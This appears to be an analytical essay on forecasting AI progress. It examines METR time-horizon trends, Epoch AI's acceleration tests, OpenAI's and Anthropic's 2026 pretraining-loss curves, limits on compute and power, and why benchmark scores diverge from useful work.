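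She said that the rate was uncertain, but the dates from her model reflected little of that uncertainty. After two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized her for entering key variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of distributions. In the simplified calculation above, Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7x a year for image recognition gives 2039. Their paper also reports faster rates. The slowest of these, 4x a year, gives 2031, and the others would give earlier dates. Her model assigned less than a 10% probability to dates as early as the current median.

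Forecasters today have better data, but they still have to pick a growth rate, or better, a range of rates, before extrapolating. The estimates of 3x and 10x a year, which differ partly in the stages of training they cover, lead to projections about 1,400-fold apart after six years. That gap is larger than the 150-fold error that Cotra's algorithmic rate produced.

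## Trends that speed up or slow down

Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress was too low from the day she chose it. A forecaster can also start from exactly the right rate and then miss because it changes. If a trend's slope goes from g₁ to g₂ after s years, and the forecaster keeps extending g₁ over a horizon of h years, then

expected log error = (g₂ − g₁) × (h − s).

Suppose AI's time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and a forecaster measures that rate correctly and extends it for two years, predicting 10.8x growth. If the doubling time drops to four months after the first year, actual growth is 26x and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4. If it rises to 14 months instead, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.8.

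Several measures of AI capability began rising faster around 2024, but the spending behind them can't keep growing at its present rate for many more years.

### How METR's doubling time fell

In March 2025, METR estimated that AI models' time horizon doubled every seven months, based on a single trend line fitted to models released since 2019. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but based this on only six models. In early 2026, METR removed some flawed tasks, added longer ones and fitted the trend again. In the new fit, the horizon doubled about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those released in 2025 alone.

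Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 11, a four-month one by 64 and a three-month one by 256. All three rates come from the same organization's data and differ mainly in how far back they go. The long-run trend includes more models, so its slope is less noisy, but many of those models worked quite differently from today's. The one-year trend describes current models, but a single unusual release can change its slope.

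Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people can't explain the change, since the doubling time barely moved when ErnestScribbler allowed for them. But the time scale itself could make the trend appear to change speed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a series of models improved at a steady pace, their time horizons would grow quickly through the first range, and the trend would seem to speed up and then slow down.

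GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about five minutes, so models crossed much of this easy stretch while METR's trend was steepening. The scale may therefore exaggerate the speedup of 2024. But the horizon also more than tripled between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling time of under five months. Both models' horizons were well past 30 minutes, so the scale doesn't account for that growth.

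When Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November 2026 update, the longest time horizons had already passed what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The update also uses a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Checking whether the doubling time is still under four months now depends partly on measures like the MCI.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which tested for a speedup on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability that the analysts built from several tests, including FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine learning code for unusual problems. The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure.

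| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One constant rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line that may bend once |
| Log-augmented linear | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The score rises as a power of time greater than 1 |
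| Exponential | The rate multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | The score goes to infinity on a finite date |

A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that a curve will predict well. Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. The analysts fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more data point to the fit and repeated the process. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for all models released in the following six months.

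The analysis also used four versions of the data, because the choice of which models to include and how to weight them can create a false trend. For example, if companies release models more often, giving every release equal weight can make progress look faster. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the curve that did best had separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, while other models gain 6.

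The label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more compute on each answer. The fit can't separate the effects of these changes. It also provides little evidence about other kinds of work, since the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately trained models for them.

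WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so recent training may have helped them less. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change in slope could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Choosing among curves that fit

The reasoning split performed best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The analysts tested how secure each result was by dropping data points one at a time (or in blocks, for daily data) and checking whether another curve would have come first. These small changes often altered the ranking, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

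This happens because smooth curves look alike over short stretches. The table shows three made-up curves for an index like the ECI. Today, all three are at 166 and rising at 14 points a year. The exponential's rate of increase grows by about 22% a year, and the hyperbola goes to infinity in five years.

| Curve | One year ago | Today | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 152 | 166 | 180 | 208 |
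| Exponential | 153 | 166 | 181 | 224 |
| Hyperbolic | 154 | 166 | 184 | 271 |

The scores from a year ago differ by about 2 points, less than the usual margin of error on a single model's score. The forecasts for six months ahead differ by less than a point, so checking them then could hardly show which curve is more accurate. The forecasts for three years ahead differ by 63 points.

For forecasts of up to a year, the choice of curve matters little, and a straight line through recent models is a reasonable default. For longer forecasts, the cause of the speedup is a better guide than how well each curve fits past data. If companies gained a new training method in 2024 and have been scaling it up since, a steeper straight line makes sense, perhaps one that flattens once most of the method's gains have been made. If better models are speeding up the research that produces the next ones, the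 forecast should use a curve that keeps getting steeper. A forecaster who can't rule out either explanation should spread the forecast across several curves, which will give a much wider range.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, but in November 2026 OpenAI's record of pretraining loss gave forecasters another break in trend to debate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the data, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

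Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and likely to keep accelerating. A steeper fall in loss is surprising under ordinary scaling because each further increase in compute normally lowers the loss by less than the last one did. Something about OpenAI's pretraining clearly changed, but it is harder to say whether that changed the long-run rate of improvement.

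The ratio of seven depends heavily on the earlier line averaging a fast drop in loss with a long plateau. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the data, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, released a year or less apart. That drop accounts for most of the decline between 2022 and early 2026. Loss then stayed nearly flat, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 almost three years later. The pace of 2026 is about seven times the average that includes this plateau, but at most about twice the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

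LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the plateau and the fall have the same explanation. gw says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then trained bigger models with compute it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another large training run. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

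The numbers fit this account fairly well. During 2026 OpenAI's loss fell to about 0.76, the level at which its models began solving open mathematical problems one after another. From GPT-4 to that point, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. That is half the pace of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so even after the steep fall in 2026, OpenAI hadn't returned to the line through those two models. A backlog would produce this pattern, but so would real acceleration that began after a plateau.

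The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the graph could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out test set is small. He also raises a concern about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A loss of 0.91 would rise to 0.96 without the model getting any worse, which would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate.

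Such an error would make the earlier line too flat and so exaggerate the acceleration. It wouldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year. The small test set makes every score less certain, but every model was scored on the same text, so any oddities in it affected all of them. A fall this large is therefore hard to dismiss entirely.

More useful evidence comes from a second company, Anthropic, whose loss curve Kaplan published on December 4. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), it runs from the first Claude to the company's most capable internal system. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR added the new curve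 to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. It now puts OpenAI's speedup at a factor of four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

Anthropic had no long plateau and showed a weaker break, which supports the backlog explanation for much of OpenAI's speedup. But if the backlog explained everything, Anthropic's loss shouldn't have sped up at all, so some real acceleration across the industry remains plausible.

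The two accounts lead to very different predictions for 2027. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI may see another leap in abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. If most of the recent fall came from a backlog, the curve should flatten well before then.

### One speedup at each company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that scores on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance had probably driven much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't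 easily check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes, offered another explanation in November 2026, before OpenAI published its loss data. The industry's speedup in 2024 was really a speedup by OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, the obvious explanation is that both adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and Anthropic did so later. The frontier didn't double its pace twice.

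The forecast depends on which of these explanations is right. If AI assistance is feeding back into research, Anthropic's slope should keep rising. If a new training method arrived late, the slope should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024, or fall back.

The Anthropic data fit more than one shape. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the scores quite well. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not a jump with a milder change in slope. A jump and a steeper slope are easy to confuse at first. A jump of 5 points and a slope that is 10 points a year steeper both put a model 5 points above the old line after six months. After two and a half years, the jump still adds only 5 points, while the steeper slope adds 25.

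### Why the ECI shows no matching break

The ECI shows no clear sign that OpenAI's pretraining began improving seven times as fast in February 2026, although one might expect such a change to appear there. The highest score rose from 156.2 that month to 166 in September, a rate of 15 to 17 points a year, compared with 14 before. The difference is within the margin of error. If the slope had only doubled, the September record would have been above 170. METR says its own index, the MCI, shows no break either.

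In a December 5 research note summarized by Techkoll, three METR researchers propose an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use many tokens of intermediate reasoning to solve a problem. Improving the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI both let models use as many output tokens as they need, so their scores reflect both abilities. OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

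This easily explains why the ECI rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss was flat, but it explains 2026 less well. The ECI stayed on a straight line as the loss began to plunge, so gains from longer reasoning would need to have slowed at about the same time. That could have happened if reinforcement learning had already delivered most of the easy improvements. The researchers offer their explanation only as a possibility.

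Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some support for treating the two abilities separately. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). A break in loss may therefore still cause a break in the ECI, but it should be a smaller one.

The industry's highest score also comes from whichever company is ahead, so one company's improvement may only replace another's. OpenAI's pretraining breakthrough has so far made almost no difference to forecasts that extended the ECI line, but a forecast that extended OpenAI's loss curve would have been badly wrong within months.

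### Money, chips and power

Slowdowns deserve as much attention as speedups, because some trends can't continue for long. Training costs have been growing 3.5x a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $525 billion in five years. For comparison, the whole industry's tracked capital spending was running at about $620 billion a year in early 2026.

Chip supply also limits how fast training compute can grow. Training compute has grown 5x a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown 2.5x a year. If both rates held and training runs didn't get longer, the largest run's share of new chips would double each year. A share that started at 2% would reach 100% in under six years.

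Electricity supply is growing more slowly still. The expert panel forecast that electricity for data centers would grow about 17% a year to 2030, in line with the International Energy Agency's forecast. Most further growth in AI compute would have to come from more efficient chips or from power that other computing now uses.

These limits make it very likely that growth in training compute will slow within about a decade, and perhaps much sooner. They don't determine exactly when, because companies can delay each one for a while.

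### A model in which slower compute delays AI by years

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. Good ideas may also get harder to find as A rises. In symbols,

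Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, within months in practice. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the company's research compute, then

growth rate of Y = constant × growth rate of research compute.

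Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because slower compute growth slows both algorithmic progress and the growth of training runs.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, as reported in 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implied. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

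Harder milestones are delayed more, because every doubling left when compute growth slows takes longer. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling adds 7 months. A milestone five doublings away arrives about three years late, and one twelve doublings away arrives seven years late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left when the slowdown starts.

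### What the seven-year delay depends on

In the model, compute is the only input to research, so more or better researchers, human or AI, don't speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If AI assistance is already speeding up research substantially, the model overstates the delay.

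It also assumes that a given proportional increase in training compute raises the horizon by the same proportion at every scale. The researchers tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizons, though the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data improved the fit to 95%. The researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence. If the flattening is real, the delay could be even longer.

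The assumption that time horizon and compute have kept a fixed relationship looks weaker than it did in 2025. The time horizon's doubling time has since fallen from seven months to four or less, and compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up to match. If the faster growth came from a one-time switch to reinforcement learning, the old relationship may return. Otherwise, any slowdown caused by slower compute growth would start from a much faster trend.

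The forecast behind the seven-year figure started from a much shorter horizon and a slower trend. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 3 hours in May 2026, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month of work (about 167 hours). If each doubling takes four months, the horizon would reach a month of work in spring 2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so there would be almost no delay. If each takes seven months, the doublings would last until September 2029, and some of them would fall in the slower period.

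It is too early to judge the projection of OpenAI's spending. The company's compute spending was still growing 3x a year in late 2026, but the projected slowdown wasn't due for another two years.

Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Grok 4 had used about five times that threshold in 2025. Evidently, training runs don't have to get much larger every year for models to improve. This weakens any forecast based only on the size of the largest training run, but it doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, whose model also counts compute for experiments.

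Companies may also slow down by choice. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing worries about AI improving itself, and Pachocki wants developers to agree on shared limits. A six-week delay hardly affects a five-year forecast, but shared limits could change one, and forecasters who only extrapolate trends don't account for them.

### How long a break takes to show

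Once a slope has changed, new models drift away from the old line, but at first the difference is too small to tell from noise. Let Δ be the change in slope and σ the typical error in a single model's score. The gap reaches two standard errors after about

t = 2σ / Δ.

Recent ECI scores have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way, which makes σ about 1.8. When the slope rose from 6 to 14 points a year, the gap would have taken between five and six months to become clear, ignoring the initial jump. A rise from 14 to 17 points a year would take over a year to become clear. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly, so the wait is usually longer, though averaging the scores of several new models shortens it.

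Published analyses have come later than that.

| Change | Estimated start | Published analysis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress with reasoning models | September 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2026 | 19 months |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | October 2025 | METR, November 2026 | 13 months |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, November 2026 | 9 months |

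Part of the delay comes from limited access to data rather than statistics. METR analyzed OpenAI's loss figures two days after the company released them, but OpenAI's own staff could watch each new model's loss during training. With reasoning models, METR suspected a speedup by March 2025, six months after the first one appeared. A forecaster who waited for strong evidence would have used the slower rate for another year.

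Reacting to every apparent break in a trend can also mislead forecasters. When an analyst has only a dozen or so models and can put the bend anywhere, two lines will nearly always fit better than one. Epoch AI partly guarded against this by using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters and by testing the curves on later data. A forecaster who suspects a break can give the new slope some weight immediately and more as new models stay close to it.

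### Seeing a break in advance

A forecaster in early 2024, before reasoning models existed, might have guessed that some new training method would come along, but couldn't have used past capability data to predict when it would arrive or what effect it would have. If gw is right, the fall in OpenAI's loss was more predictable, because outsiders knew that the company had fallen behind on pretraining and would presumably catch up, though they didn't know when.

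A slowdown is often easier to anticipate than a speedup, because companies announce budgets and data centers years ahead and forecasters can work out the costs from public figures. Forecasters can still get the date badly wrong, as the tournament team did in 2022 when it rejected a steep compute trend and expected spending to level off.

Forecasters can see some breaks coming if they track each company separately. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 160 and its scores rise by 14 points a year, while a rival is at 155 and gaining 20. The rival takes the lead in ten months. From then on, the top score rises by 20 points a year, although neither company has changed its pace. Someone extrapolating only the top score would see an unexplained acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic has been improving faster than OpenAI, the ECI's next break may happen this way.

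For breaks that give no such warning, a forecaster can only estimate how often they happen. The ECI data go back to March 2022 and contain one clear break in about four years. That suggests a chance of about 22% in any given year, but because the estimate rests on a single event, its 90% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 70%.

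## Why a correct compute forecast can still miss what models do

A forecaster who avoids all of these errors and predicts next year's training compute exactly still has to work out what a model trained with that much compute will do. More compute lowers pretraining loss, lower loss tends to raise benchmark scores, and models with higher scores tend to do more useful work. The relation between compute and loss is the most regular of the three, but it holds only while the training method stays the same. The relation between scores and useful work is the loosest.

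### From compute to loss

When developers train larger and larger models by the same method, the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

L = E + k × C^(−α).

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. If, to use made-up values, E is 0.5, the removable part is now 0.4, and α is 0.1, then ten times as much compute lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.82. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.75, a slightly smaller gain than the first.

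The law is regular enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But k, α and even the starting point change when a developer changes the data or the algorithms.

GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and its loss was 0.876, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. If each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.034, reaching the 0.76 that OpenAI achieved in 2026 would take more than four such increases, or over 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Even if GPT-4 had used no more compute than GPT-3, that would be several times as much as the largest known training run. Most of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 must therefore have come from better methods and data. OpenAI plotted its losses by date, so outsiders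 can't directly check how much of the fall came from compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis.

The choice of test text could also distort the loss. OpenAI measures it on code, so putting more code into the training data might lower it without making the model better at anything else. This seems a small problem, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured their losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous mix, and got much the same results with each.

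### Why benchmark scores jump

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who could predict the loss, but who said a lower loss produced greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Forecasters need a more specific measure, and they usually choose benchmark scores.

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it can't follow a straight line for long. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, such as

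score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (A − D))),

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. In the table, s is 1 and ability rises by exactly one unit a year. The last column is the forecast of someone who expects each year's gain in points to repeat.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Forecast made a year earlier |
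|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | |
| 2 | −3 | 5% | |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% | 19% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% | 103% |
| 9 | 4 | 98% | 102% |

The same yearly progress adds 3 points at the start, 23 in the middle and 3 at the end. The forecasts are too low before the midpoint and too high after it, and two of the later ones exceed 100%. A forecaster can avoid these errors by extrapolating the log odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which rise by one unit every year in this example.

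The log odds are hard to measure near zero. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 2% and 5% differ by three answers, which could easily be luck, yet the difference represents a full year of progress. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, is an extreme example. Willison (2024) quotes its creator, François Chollet, as saying that the score took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the puzzles' public training set, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

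Extrapolating in log odds, which allows for the S-curve, would have suggested that models could soon start to solve a benchmark that had looked hopeless. The exact forecast depends on how far below 1% GPT-3's true success rate was, which the forecaster would have needed to know. If it was 0.5%, another four years of the same progress leads to about 36% in 2028. If it was 0.1%, the forecast for 2028 is 73%. Both forecasts are still far too slow, because o3 had exceeded both figures by December 2024.

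In 2022 a group led by Google researchers listed many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. The next year, Stanford researchers showed that all-or-nothing scoring produced much of the suddenness. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to about 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. A test that gave credit for each step would show steady improvement.

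That explanation works better in hindsight than in advance, because a forecaster has to know how many steps the task takes and how reliable models are at each one. By 2024 researchers could predict a model's average score over many tasks fairly well from its compute, but scores on single tasks were still much harder to predict.

When OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a little unfair to outside forecasters, who couldn't have made such a prediction because they had never seen the figures. OpenAI's staff had the figures, and they had used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on some simple programming problems, so such predictions are sometimes possible. But there is no sign that anyone had a list of abilities matched to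 losses, so even a perfect forecast of the 2026 loss wouldn't have led a forecaster to expect solutions to famous mathematical problems.

### Equal loss, very different scores

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison comes from Kaplan's December 2026 essay responding to OpenAI's loss record, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives both scores and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

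| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On Epoch AI's own index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, so the choice of index changes the result by only a couple of points.

A forecaster who had predicted all four losses perfectly and relied on them would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the most capable of these models. It came third, 12 points behind o3, despite its tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

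Compute still mattered for o3, but in a later stage of training. OpenAI scaled up both reinforcement learning and the reasoning behind each answer by another factor of ten, and performance again improved with more compute. But o1 had already gained 15.5 of the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o. Most of the improvement therefore came when OpenAI introduced its new method, and the arrival of a new method is harder to forecast than its later scaling. The comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because OpenAI introduced both together.

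Anthropic picked these few models to illustrate the limits of loss. Ivanov's analysis is more systematic, covering 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A formula that combines each model's loss with its release date explains 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. At a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model released 18 months after another with the same loss should score about 10 points higher.

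So the relation between loss and scores is fairly regular, provided the forecaster also allows for improvement in everything done after pretraining. As Ivanov acknowledges, the same rate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. The relation can also fail completely in odd cases. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some of the actual text a probability of zero.

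### From scores to useful work

Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style time horizons to compare benchmark results with real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal horizons for matching models. The original *AI 2027* scenario gave ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam also compared OpenAI's and Google's figures with the best model in the industry on September 1. That model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Using the best model instead of matching models makes the ratios about four times as large, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

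The OpenAI data come from the November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracked research tasks that employees handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates for two task lengths. One can convert these rates into horizons by assuming that the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, and by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

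| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, since each pair comes from only two success rates, and the 80% figures extend the line to much shorter tasks than those in the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratio implies. The table also helps explain why Naam found such slow growth, because the 80% horizon grew by only 30% in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones, so the growth rate depends heavily on how reliable the work has to be.

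Critics of Naam's comparison have suggested that some of the tasks the agents failed were impossible, for example because an instruction was wrong or the agent lacked access to something it needed. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them, and it would have no 80% horizon. If 15% were impossible, the October horizon on the remaining tasks would be 34 minutes, which would roughly halve Naam's ratio for OpenAI. METR's tasks have known solutions or clear scoring, so this problem affects them much less.

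The time estimates may differ as well. METR timed people on many of its tasks, whereas a company usually has to guess how long a delegated task would have taken. METR's horizons may be off by a factor of 2.3, and ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Errors of this size matter, but they are too small to explain the whole factor of 33.

Employees also choose what to delegate. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks agents are good at, which would exaggerate it. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. The mix matters a great deal because success varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex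 coding tasks for running models.

Another objection is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, especially beyond the 16 hours or so that METR can measure reliably. Anthropic may also be well ahead of the two companies that supplied the data, which would weaken the comparison with the industry's best model but not the comparison of matching models. Anthropic does report fast growth on a different measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

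A sizable gap probably remains after these objections. The tasks that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on, and much real work isn't easy to score or train on. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

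Even success on real tasks doesn't carry over fully to a company's output. OpenAI reported in the September installment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. By October, the daily running time of agents had grown elevenfold per researcher, but running time doesn't measure the quality of the work.

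The gap doesn't always make AI less useful than its scores suggest. In 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores were roughly right, but AI companies earned nearly twice the revenue forecasters expected. Naam's factor of 33 comes from one company's research tasks at one success rate, so it isn't a general correction for benchmark projections. Customers may pay for an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot.

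### Tasks with no trend to extend

All of this assumes there is a trend to extrapolate. Erdil objected in 2025 that extrapolation misses tasks AI can't yet do at all, and he expects those tasks to supply most of AI's future economic value.

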